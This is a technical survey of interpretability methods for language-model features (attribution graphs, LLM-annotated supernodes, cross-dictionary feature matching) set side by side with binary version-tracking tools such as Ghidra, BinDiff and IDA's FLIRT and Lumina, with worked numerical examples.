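Another ranking uses each feature's effect on the output. A researcher sets the feature to zero, runs the network again and measures the change. This takes one run for each active feature, although there are faster, less accurate estimates. The ranking can miss a feature that has a substitute, because the output barely changes when only one of the two is missing. It can also favor features whose removal merely disrupts the model. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that randomly chosen features often suppressed the model's original answer more than carefully chosen ones did, but didn't lead the model to any particular new answer.

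A researcher can also look for features that distinguish two datasets. *ESSI* (2026) uses such a score for images. Slightly simplified, the score for feature $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(A)}{\sum_j \mu_j(A)} - \frac{\mu_i(B)}{\sum_j \mu_j(B)}$$

where $\mu_i(A)$ is the feature's average activation on dataset $A$ and the sum covers every feature in the dictionary. Suppose a feature accounts for 3% of all activation on medical questions and 0.5% on other questions. It scores 0.025. A feature that accounts for 4% on both scores zero, even if the network could not answer a medical question without it. Incidental differences can also raise a score. *ESSI* reduces this problem by averaging only over the part of each image that shows the concept, because images of different concepts share similar backgrounds. Texts have no equally obvious background to remove.

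The same subtraction can compare two models, such as a model before and after further training, if one dictionary works for both. The comparison would miss anything the second model had learned that the dictionary has no feature for.

Other rankings are specific to one task. Ranking by the model's error rate, as Kerrigan and colleagues do in SAEfarer, finds features that accompany mistakes, but a feature may be active on difficult articles without causing the errors. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies networks that control robots, compares three rankings, which favour features whose activation changes at recurring events, features that are highly active near those events, and features that are highly active throughout the task. It also includes a random selection of working features to test whether each ranking does better than chance.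 Most of the rankings in this section could use the same check.

Finally, a person or a language model can score features by how interesting they look. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) applies this idea to ordinary classifiers, whose features are properties of the data. It finds that some features with no predictive power rank high, because a property that appears irrelevant often seems interesting. In a network, a wrong label could also make a feature look interesting. If a feature labelled "basketball" is active on a tax form, the network may be doing something strange, or the label may be wrong.

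### From a prompt to a small graph

An attribution graph narrows the search by starting from one prompt. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source library for making these graphs, which people can also use through Neuronpedia. The work has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses a prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is".
2. The software computes the graph. It starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability, and works backwards to the features and input tokens that contributed to them. It holds the network's attention pattern fixed, so that it can calculate each direct link exactly.
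3. The software prunes the graph to the features and links that carry a chosen share of the influence on the output. In the library's example, these shares are 80% for the features and other nodes and 95% for the links.
4. The researcher reads the evidence for the remaining features, pins the important ones, and groups those with similar roles into supernodes.
5. The researcher changes the activation of some features and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

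For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo started from a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features for Gemma 2 2B. Their graph contained 1,182 of them, or about one in 2,100. Heavier pruning can leave fewer than 100. Reverse engineers similarly narrow their search by following references to one suspicious string and leaving most functions unread.

The graph has gaps that pruning doesn't explain. Because the software holds attention fixed, the graph often lacks the features that determine where the network attends. Its error nodes represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and if much of the influence comes from them, the graph may omit an important part of the computation. It also misses any feature that matters only for other prompts.

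Another problem is that similar features often appear at several layers, filling a graph with near-duplicates (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026, *CLT-Forge*). A cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature read at one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later layers, reduces the duplication but takes a lot of compute to train. Annotators can group the remaining duplicates into supernodes.

Making supernodes by hand is slow. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that fully annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours, and Birardi and Paulo report a similar estimate. At that rate, a thousand graphs would take one person between six months and a year of full-time work.

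### Supernodes made by people and by a language model

Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini group the features. It first writes a description of each feature from five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups and assigns the rest in batches of 50, leaving out any that seem irrelevant. Finally, it merges groups, drops weak ones and moves misplaced features. Patel and colleagues instructed it to keep a feature for a concept, such as "Texas", separate from one that makes the network output the word. The process costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585.

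The results were compared with 15 graphs that people had annotated. For each supernode, a language model wrote a description and was then tested on two tasks. In feature detection, it had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the supernode. In text detection, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

| Who made the groups | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
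|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, 100 most influential features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, whole graph | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | not given | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The second row is the closest match in size to the people's groups. It clearly leads in feature detection but has no lead in text detection. The ranking on feature detection stayed the same when Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 took the tests.

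The feature detection test probably favours GPT-5 mini over people. The model grouped features by their descriptions, and the test checks whether a group's description matches those of its members. People may have grouped features by their links in the graph or their role in the prompt, which a description need not mention. The 93.4% may also be partly due to the choice of wrong answers, which came from the features left ungrouped. Once the model has grouped everything relevant in the whole graph, the remaining features are mostly unrelated and easy to reject.

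A better test used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about other countries. To answer, a model has to get from the city to the state or country and then to the capital. The pipeline found a supernode for this intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the others, the features were in the graph but the pipeline didn't group them, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no such features. When Patel and colleagues suppressed the supernodes, the probability of the right answer fell, and when they doubled the supernodes' activation, it rose. This is good evidence that the groups matter to the output. However, the researchers knew in advance to look for "Texas", whereas someone exploring an unfamiliar prompt wouldn't know which intermediate step to look for.

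The pipeline was worse at naming the network's own neurons than transcoder features, even though neurons have more stable addresses. On the same questions, it put 60.2% of transcoder features into supernodes but only 21.6% of neurons. In a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont supernode among the features but not among the neurons.

### A thousand graphs and two discoveries

Cheap annotation also makes it possible to search for interesting prompts. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, annotated a graph for each, and had GPT-5.4 rate every graph from 1 to 10 on five questions:

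- Does the network use a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, or reason in several steps?
- Does it work on several possible answers at once, or combine separate routes to one answer?
- Do the important supernodes represent ideas that go beyond particular words?
- Does the network reach its answer in a way that a knowledgeable person would not expect?
- Is there anything else worth a researcher's attention?

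The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs, read those themselves, and found two of them interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the model predicted "Fork". The graph had several groups of river features, although the prompt did not mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest that it was planning ahead. The river features could also be part of how the model represents "North Fork", a common river name, and the paper reports no intervention to distinguish these explanations. The other graph was for a sentence about an Academy Award, and had separate supernodes for competing categories such as animation and documentary.

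Annotating 1,000 graphs at about 5 cents each would cost around $50, plus the cost of the ratings. That compares well with a year of manual work. But Patel and colleagues did not report reading a random sample of the 990 rejected graphs, so nobody knows how many of those were interesting. They had also kept only passages where the model's most likely next word was correct. This excluded the model's mistakes, which many researchers would want to examine first.

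### Where the names fail

Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that a language model adds numbers along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. The supernodes did not reveal these routes. A language model sorted all 1,885 supernodes by name and judged that only 12 of the names described an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% described a symbol in the text, such as a digit or a plus sign, and another 29% concerned producing some number.

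Even so, on 20 of these graphs the supernodes scored 87% on feature detection, well above the groups people made in the main comparison. Patel and colleagues note that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it captures the structure that matters. For example, "digit tokens" accurately names a group of features that respond to digits, but it doesn't explain how the network carries the one.

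The method suits the capitals questions because the missing step has a name that appears in the features' top texts. A step in a calculation often has no such name. The interestingness filter would make this worse because its ratings are based on the supernode names and a few descriptions. An addition graph full of groups like "plus signs" would probably get a low rating, and no one would look at it.

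### Probe prompting and ADAG

Birardi and Paulo name a feature by how it behaves on related prompts. A language model writes four or five probes that resemble the original prompt, and the software records where each feature is most active on them. Fixed rules then assign a role. For example, one feature peaks on the final word "is" in the Dallas prompt. On the probes it peaks on "the", "as" and "is", usually just before "capital", so the rules name it "Say (capital)" rather than treating it as a detector for "is". A researcher can trace every name back to the rule that produced it, which is harder with a language model's judgement. The researchers set the thresholds by trying them on pilot graphs and did not measure how much the results depend on them.

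For the Dallas prompt, their method grouped 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while Neuronpedia annotators had pinned 21 features in five supernodes for the same prompt's graph. The larger set carries 53% of the influence from input to output, compared with 30% for the smaller one. A person can read 21 features in an afternoon, but few would check 458.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing the features for one state and amplifying those for Texas, Dallas and Austin, to see whether the model would change its answer to Austin. Starting from the 49 other states, it did so in 40 cases with their Texas groups and in 38 with the human ones, a negligible difference. Random features never worked, and the most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to meaning, worked in at most six cases, so the concept names provided information that the influence ranking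 did not. A case counted as a success if any of several combinations of supernodes produced the switch. Across all pairs tested, the method succeeded for 73% of state capitals and 78% of book characters, but for only 42% of products' founders and 19% of painters' first names.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by what they do over a whole set of prompts. For each neuron and prompt, the software calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. For two neurons, let $a$ be the similarity of their inputs and $b$ the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity on one prompt is

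$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

and the software averages this over every prompt in which both appear. A pair with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ gets 0.18, although the plain average is 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions get zero, so they are unlikely to end up in one group. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

On the Dallas question, the researchers set to zero the activations of a group that ADAG had labelled "Dallas Texas". The probability of Austin fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of Oklahoma rose to 22.1%. They also had an expert describe eight supernodes that people had made earlier, and scored the descriptions by how well another model could predict the neurons' behaviour from them. The expert and a language model scored about the same on inputs, with means of 0.78 and 0.77, but on outputs the language model scored 0.81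 and the expert 0.65. The language model had an advantage because, for each group, the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts according to the same score.

ADAG can also compare many versions of one prompt. The researchers applied it to about 150 variants of a question that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B to give unsafe medical advice. They found that suppressing some groups of neurons made such answers much more common, while suppressing others made them rarer. A single graph would not show which of its features explain why different wordings get different answers.

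| Method | What it groups | Evidence for grouping | Where the groups apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Mainly transcoder features | Written descriptions | One graph |
| Birardi and Paulo | Cross-layer transcoder features | Activations on related prompts | One graph, with names that match across prompts of the same kind |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons | Contributions from inputs and to outputs | Every prompt in the set |

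Nobody has run the three on the same graphs with the same tests, so their scores do not show which is best. All three also rely heavily on the capitals questions, where the intermediate step is unusually easy to recognise.

### Reusing a graph's annotations

Circuit-tracer stores a graph's annotations in the graph's URL. Anyone with the link can open the annotated graph, and a program can extract the supernodes from the URL and use them in an intervention. But a researcher who makes a new graph with the same features starts without those groups, unless someone gives them the link. Draye's library stores each feature's explanation by layer and index, so one explanation can be used in every graph where the feature appears. Users can also define clusters in the library, but the paper describes no way to reuse a cluster in another graph.

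In their swaps, a rare case of reuse, Birardi and Paulo amplified the human-made supernodes from the Dallas graph while the model answered questions about the other 49 states. This worked for 38 of them, so the features had a similar effect outside the prompt they were grouped for, although all the questions had the same form.

Graphs for less uniform prompts also overlap. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) made graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts for each. The less important parts differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The overlap was weaker for reasoning than for toxicity or sentiment. A random feature is absent from most graphs, so a feature that appears 21 times as often might still be absent from many. The result still suggests that researchers would often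 encounter features that somebody had already studied.

None of these papers reports how often researchers open or reuse each other's saved graphs. A browser could make reuse easier by saving each supernode as a named list of features and suggesting the name when most of those features appear in a new graph. Some names would not transfer well, though. Patel and colleagues tell the model to decide how finely to group features for each prompt, so in the Dallas graph several southern states may share one supernode while Texas has its own. Reusing that shared supernode for a question about Atlanta would hide Georgia among the other states. Annotators also sometimes include a feature with several meanings because one of them fits the prompt, and the name they give it could be wrong the next time it is active.

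## Carrying annotations from one version of a program to the next

A supernode's name can be wrong as soon as the prompt changes. A function's name lasts longer, but the database attaches it to an address, and a new build of the program moves most addresses. LRQA's practitioner guide, *Version Tracking in Ghidra*, recommends copying the old annotations to the new version so that the analyst doesn't have to repeat much of the work.

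### What a rebuild changes

If a developer adds 64 bytes of code to a function near the start of a program, every later function moves 64 bytes along, and a comment attached to an old address may now sit in the middle of unrelated code. The bytes of unedited functions can change too, because a call instruction usually contains the distance to the function it calls, and this distance changes if the new code lies between them. A newer compiler or a different optimisation setting can cause larger differences. It may use other registers, reorder instructions, copy a small function into its callers, or move part of a large function into a function of its own.

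Tools that carry annotations to a new build look for each old function's counterpart there, then copy over the name, types and comments. They usually start with strict comparisons, which miss any function that changed, and then use looser ones on the functions still unmatched.

### Hashes and library signatures

The strictest method computes a hash of each function and looks for the same hash in the new version. According to Ghidra's *Version Tracking Program Correlators*, Ghidra can compare the exact bytes, the instructions with their operands (the registers, numbers and addresses they use) blanked out, or only the instruction names, such as `mov`. It reports an exact match if only one function in each version has a given hash, and scores that match 1.0 for both similarity and confidence.

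If several functions match, Ghidra lists the possible pairs and reports a confidence of $\log_{10}(10/N)$, where $N$ is the total number of matching functions in the two programs. The confidence is 0.40 with two matching functions in each program and just below zero with six in each.

FLIRT, which IDA has had since 1996 according to Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0*, applies a similar idea to standard libraries. Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* estimates that library functions make up half of an average program, and analysing them again teaches people little. A FLIRT signature is the first 32 bytes of a function, with wildcards for the bytes that vary. If two library functions share those bytes, IDA compares a checksum of the bytes that follow, up to the next variable one. If the checksums also match, it looks for a later byte that differs or compares the functions they call. For example,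 `_strupr` and `_strlwr`, which convert text to upper and lower case, differ only in that the first calls `_toupper` and the second calls `_tolower`, so IDA has to recognise those smaller functions before it can name the larger ones that call them.

Some functions, such as `_remove` and `_unlink`, still can't be told apart because their code is the same, so the person who builds the signature file chooses which names to include. Hex-Rays considers a wrong name worse than a missing one and leaves out functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to something with a name. In the company's own test on a "Hello, world!" program, FLIRT recognised all but one function and made no mistakes, but the program is very small and Hex-Rays had already prepared signatures for its library.

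Analysts can also turn their own names into signatures. Hex-Rays' *Makesig* describes exporting the named functions from one release and applying them to the next, which works if the compiler settings have not changed much. IDA then displays these functions as library functions because their names came from a signature file, so a colleague could easily mistake an analyst's guess for a confirmed identification.

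Lumina lets IDA users share function names, types and comments with people they have never met. IDA sends an MD5 hash of each function to a server, which returns any annotations stored under that hash. Since IDA 9.5, the public server has held 50 million curated function signatures, according to Hex-Rays' *Overview* of Lumina. If somebody submits new notes for a known hash, the server scores the old and new notes, uses the higher-scoring set and keeps the other in its history. Hex-Rays says that new notes must be "better and more complete", but does not explain the scoring. If completeness counts for much, the wrong name `decrypt_packet` with a full set of argument types and five comments could replace the correct name `crc32_packet` with no types or comments.

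Exact hashes are no use for a function that the developer has edited, unless somebody has already submitted notes on the edited version.

### Matching by shape and by neighbours

BinDiff, Google's open-source comparison tool, can match functions whose instructions differ by comparing their control-flow graphs, in which each basic block is a node and each possible jump between blocks is an edge. According to zynamics' *BinDiff Manual*, each function gets a signature made up of its numbers of blocks, edges and calls. A function with 12 blocks, 17 edges and four calls has a match if each program has exactly one function with that signature.

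Other attributes help when the signature is ambiguous. One is the product of prime numbers assigned to the names of the function's instructions. If `mov` is 2 and `cmp` is 5, any function consisting of two `mov` instructions and one `cmp` has the product 20, whatever their order. The product stays the same if the compiler reorders the instructions, but not if it replaces them with different ones.

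BinDiff then spreads matches through the call graph, which records which functions call which. Thirty functions in a large program may share a signature, but perhaps only one of them is among the six that a matched function calls. BinDiff therefore searches the callers and callees of each new match, adds any unique pairs, and repeats the search from those. Once it finds no more, it tries the next attribute on the functions still unmatched. As one of its last resorts, it pairs callees in the order a matched function calls them. zynamics rates the quality of these matches "very poor", though they may be right if the callers really correspond.

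A function's similarity score combines the shares of its graph that match. With the manual's approximate weights, it is

$$S = c\,(0.25\,e + 0.15\,b + 0.10\,i + 0.50\,m)$$

where $e$, $b$ and $i$ are the matched shares of edges, blocks and instructions, $m$ measures how closely an index of the two graphs' shapes agrees, and $c$ is the confidence in the methods that produced the match. Take an edited function with $e = 0.8$, $b = 0.9$, $i = 0.95$ and $m = 0.7$. The sum is 0.78, and a confidence of 0.9 lowers it to 0.70. The same function matched by a weak method with a confidence of 0.3 would score 0.23.

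Diaphora (2024), an IDA plug-in first released in 2015, compares programs using dozens of rules based on bytes, assembly code and graphs. It also compares decompiled code. Ghidra has a similar option called BSim, which is also used by ghidriff, a comparison tool built on Ghidra. BSim summarises each function's control flow and data flow as a list of features taken from the decompiler, and uses the call graph to choose between conflicting matches.

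### Five names and a new build

Suppose version 2 of the earlier packet program comes out, and the analyst uses Ghidra to transfer five names from version 1.

| Name in version 1 | What changed | Best match in version 2 | Similarity | Is the name right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `crc32_packet` | Only the location of its table | The same function | 1.0 | Yes |
| `parse_header` | The developer added a length check | The edited function | 0.998 | Yes, but one comment is out of date |
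| `handle_login` | The compiler split it in two | The piece that handles failures | 0.77 | No |
| `set_write_timeout` | A field moved | The function that sets the read timeout | 1.0 | No |
| `set_read_timeout` | A field moved | The function that sets the write timeout | 1.0 | No |

The checksum function fails the exact-bytes test because the instruction that reads the table now contains a different address. It matches once Ghidra blanks out the operands. The match is unique in both versions, so its confidence is 1.0, and all the function's annotations can transfer.

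No hash matches `parse_header`, so Ghidra has to use its neighbours. Its reference correlator looks at the functions and data that each function refers to and that already have accepted matches. An item that few functions refer to gets a high weight, based on the logarithm of its probability, and each unmatched reference counts as if its probability were one half. Suppose both versions of `parse_header` refer to the same three matched items, each of which appears in one function in 500, and the new version also calls one unmatched function. If the weights are plain logarithms, the matched items count 6.2 each and the unmatched call 0.7. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights:

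$$\sqrt{\frac{3 \times 6.2^2}{3 \times 6.2^2 + 0.7^2}} \approx 0.998$$

The score is high because the two functions refer to the same things, even though they use them differently. If the analyst had written "never checks the length" in the old function, that comment would also transfer, even though it is false for the new one.

The source code of `handle_login` did not change, but a newer compiler moved its rarely used failure code into a separate function. The old function referred to five matched items, all equally rare. The main piece now refers to two of them and the failure piece to the other three, so their similarities to the old function are about $\sqrt{2/5} = 0.63$ and $\sqrt{3/5} = 0.77$. Ghidra discards matches when no candidate is clearly best, so it may offer neither. If it offers the failure piece and the analyst accepts, a function that only rejects logins gets the name `handle_login`.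 Ghidra allows each function only one counterpart, so it then blocks the main piece from taking the name.

This mistake can spread. Ghidra can use an accepted match to suggest matches for other functions that the matched functions refer to. It counts each suggestion as a vote, so a wrong match adds votes for other wrong matches.

The timeout functions are the most dangerous case, because a strict method produces the error. In version 1, the two functions had the same instructions, except that the read function stored its number at position 32 of a structure and the write function at position 40. The developer then added an eight-byte field near the start of the structure, which moved the positions to 40 and 48. The new read function now has the same bytes as the old write function, so Ghidra pairs them with a similarity and confidence of 1.0. The old read function and the new write function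 remain, and they differ only in the operand. A tool that sets matched functions aside, as BinDiff does, would pair these too and complete the swap. An analyst who sorted the results by score and checked only the weakest would miss the error.

### Whether anyone reviews a match

Ghidra's *Version Tracking Matches Table* defines a match as an "opinion" that two functions are equivalent, which a person can accept or reject. The tools differ in how easily the analyst can skip this step:

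| Tool | Does a person review matches before the tool applies them? |
|---|---|
| FLIRT | Not one by one. Someone chooses the functions when building the signature file, and IDA applies the file |
| Lumina | With "View all", the analyst chooses from a list. "Pull all" applies everything |
| BinDiff | The analyst can inspect the matches and import selected ones, or port everything at once |
| Diaphora | The analyst sees lists of "Best", "Partial" and "Unmatched" functions and can add matches by hand |
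| Ghidra's Version Tracking | The analyst accepts or rejects matches, unless she runs the automatic version |
| Binary Ninja's Binary Similarity | The analyst chooses "Review matches first" or "Apply matches automatically" |

Bulk transfer can also damage the newer database. Hex-Rays' *Lumina* advises taking a snapshot before using "Pull all", since the command may overwrite the analyst's own changes. BinDiff replaces the names of local variables in the open database when it ports annotations. If an analyst has already corrected some names in version 2, BinDiff could replace them with older guesses from version 1.

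Ghidra's automatic mode runs seven correlators in a fixed order, accepts the most likely matches and applies their annotations. Ghidra's developers describe it as conservative but do not promise that it avoids all mistakes. By default, it also applies matches suggested by other matches if they have enough votes and no conflicts (Ghidra's help page for version 12.0 lists the settings). The analyst can later clear an accepted match, which removes the annotations that came with it.

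Binary Ninja added Binary Similarity to its Ultimate edition in version 6.0, released in September 2026. Binary Ninja presents it as a framework for running different matching methods rather than a rival to BinDiff. It uses BinDiff to match functions with a similar structure, and WARP to match functions that are identical apart from instructions that vary with the build. Binary Ninja's *5.1 Helion* (2025) introduced WARP, with plans for plug-ins that would let Ghidra, IDA, angr and Radare use WARP signatures. A resolver can combine the results and apply those above thresholds that the user sets. According to Binary Ninja's *Binary Similarity (Experimental)*, users who want to inspect every result should leave the resolver out. Users can also arrange several releases in a graph to compare each one with its predecessor.

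The tools also keep different records of where a name came from. Ghidra saves the matching session in the project, so a colleague can later see which match supplied a name and which algorithm found it. Its developers recommend keeping accepted matches partly for this reason. Binary Ninja saves the transferred names but currently keeps the list of matches only in memory. After the analyst closes the program, a name from a weak match looks the same as one from an exact match, unless she made a note. Hex-Rays' *2026 product direction priorities* (2026) promises a "Knowledge Engine" that would explain why two functions match, which would help if the explanation stayed with the name.

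### How often the matches are right

The manuals for BinDiff, Version Tracking, Lumina and Binary Similarity give no error rates. zynamics, the developer of BinDiff, rates each matching method in words, from "very good" to "very poor". Ghidra's developers tell users not to compare Version Tracking scores across correlators, and a score of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of such matches are correct.

Research benchmarks usually compile the same source code in several ways and test whether a tool can match each function to its counterpart. A common measure is how often the right function ranks first among a set of candidates, which depends heavily on the number of candidates. Suppose a tool ranks the right function above any single wrong one 99.99% of the time, and its errors are independent. It ranks the right one first 99% of the time among 100 candidates, but only 3% of the time among 34,146,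 the number of functions that Binary Ninja finds in a copy of the Windows kernel. Spreading matches from neighbours helps so much partly because it reduces the number of candidates. With only five, the same tool is right 99.96% of the time.

How the code was compiled also matters. A new compiler version may change only registers and a few instructions, and a comparison that ignores operands can tolerate some of that. A different optimisation level can merge or split functions, so that some have no single counterpart. A different processor architecture changes nearly every instruction, so hashes and instruction counts no longer match, although the general shape of the graph may stay the same. *SigmaDiff* (2024) therefore compares decompiled code, since a decompiler translates both programs into similar C-like code. According to the paper, Diaphora compares decompiled code poorly because it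 treats the code as strings of text. But the decompiler's guesses introduce errors of their own.

Successive releases of one product are usually easier to match, because the developer tends to keep the same processor and similar compiler settings and edits only part of the source. In zynamics' example of a Microsoft security update, BinDiff found only three changed functions in the file-sharing driver `srv.sys`. Two Six Technologies' *Hashashin update* compared 60 builds of libcurl, a library for transferring data, and found that neighbouring releases were very similar, apart from some outliers. But the company's faster matching method produced many false matches on libcurl and OpenSSL, which the developers suspect came from nearly empty functions. The tests in *Efficient Features for Function Matching* are closer to the analyst's situation than most benchmarks, because they use versions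 of the Linux kernel, the OpenSSH server and a Firefox library.

Developers also add and delete functions between releases, so some functions have no counterpart in the other version. Many laboratory tests leave out this case. A matching tool that always returns its best candidate will give the name of a deleted function to a new one.

High average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. If an update changes 100 of a program's 10,000 functions, and a tool matches all the unchanged ones but only half of the changed ones, it is still correct for 99.5% of functions. An analyst studying a security patch cares mainly about the 100 changed functions, and half of those would have a wrong name or none.

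## Carrying feature labels across dictionaries and checkpoints

A feature label is often harder to carry forward than a function name, because many features may have no counterpart in the new dictionary.

Three kinds of change can strand a label:

- Somebody retrains the dictionary on the same network from a different random start. The numbering changes, and so do some of the features.
- Somebody trains a larger dictionary on the same network. One old feature may correspond to several new ones.
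- The developer trains the network further. The activations change, so the old dictionary may describe them less well.

A new release can combine all three. In every case, a label can move only if somebody finds the new feature it belongs to.

### Comparing directions and comparing activations

The quickest way to compare two features is to compare their decoder columns, the directions they stand for. If $d_i$ is a column of the old dictionary and $d'_j$ a column of the new one, their cosine similarity is

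$$c_{ij} = \frac{d_i\cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two feature directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Calculating it requires no text, but the result is meaningful only if both dictionaries describe the same point in the same network or in closely related networks.

A researcher can instead run the same texts through both dictionaries and compare the activations $f_i$ and $f'_j$:

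$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f'^2_j]}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. The result is 1 if the features are active on the same tokens in the same proportions, and 0 if they are never active together. Subtracting each feature's average activation first gives the Pearson correlation.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that cosine and activation similarity agreed closely in a pair of GPT-2 dictionaries when the cosine was above 0.5. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the two measures need not agree. For example, two features could both add the direction for "a large number", one only in sports reports and the other only in recipes. Their cosine would be 1 and their activation similarity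 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody replaces a dictionary of three features with one of four. The table gives the cosines.

| Old label | New feature 1, active on "Monday", "Friday" | New feature 2, active on "40 km", "12 litres" | New feature 3, active on "three loaves", "two sisters" | New feature 4, active on closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
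| A number with the thing it counts | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| First word of a recipe step | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The label "days of the week" can move to feature 1. The number feature has split in two. If measurements accounted for 60% of its activation energy (its average squared activation) and counted objects for 40%, and the new features divide these texts without overlap, their activation similarities to the old feature are $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ and $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. The old label is true of both new features but too broad, and someone who read it on feature 3 would wrongly expect that feature to activate on "40 km".

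The recipe feature has no partner, but a matching method may assign it one anyway. Many researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature its own partner and maximizes total similarity. Here the best total is 0.97 + 0.78 + 0.21 = 1.96, reached by pairing the recipe feature with feature 3. A tool that copied labels across every pair would mislabel "three loaves" as the first word of a recipe step.

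Researchers therefore set a minimum similarity, often 0.7. After looking at the data, Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, so a single threshold may not suit every network.

### Dictionaries from different random starts

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one sublayer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both, changing only the random starting weights. A feature counted as shared if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary by encoder rows and by decoder columns, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of features were shared, and in their largest test, on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

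They then trained seven more. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Unmatched features had lower label scores on average, but some had very good ones. The paper gives labels for several pairs:

| Cosine | Label in one dictionary | Label of its partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | Characters inside longer words, often not English |
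| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions, usually in legal citations | Punctuation marks |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers | Percent signs after numbers |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" |

Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs for their label scores, so the table cannot show how often labels agree at a given cosine. The label about Supreme Court citations scored 0.865 on detection, but an annotator could not tell from that score that the feature might be missing from the next dictionary.

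Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Features reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study partly because the networks and dictionaries differ, and partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder columns.

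The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could use the label alone to tell whether a feature was stable, with 88% accuracy. A maintainer could use this to decide which labels are worth trying to carry. Losing the others may also matter less, since removing unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed.

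Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those features reappeared, yet some had labels with high detection scores. Testing labels more thoroughly would therefore not show which ones will survive retraining.

Across runs, unstable features together lie in roughly the same lower-dimensional part of activation space, but their individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, made from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. New dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe a plane equally well, and the random initialization affects which set training finds. They do not claim that this explains every unstable feature. Where it does, a note about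 the whole plane could outlast a note about any one direction in it, though each dashboard describes only a single feature.

### How much a match guarantees

Two features with similar directions may still affect the network differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, networks that turn images into lists of numbers. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner from a dictionary trained from a different random start, and compared the changes in the network's output on 500 images. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each setting.

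| Network and layer | Features in the dictionary | All pairs that passed | Pairs that passed when both cosines exceeded 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

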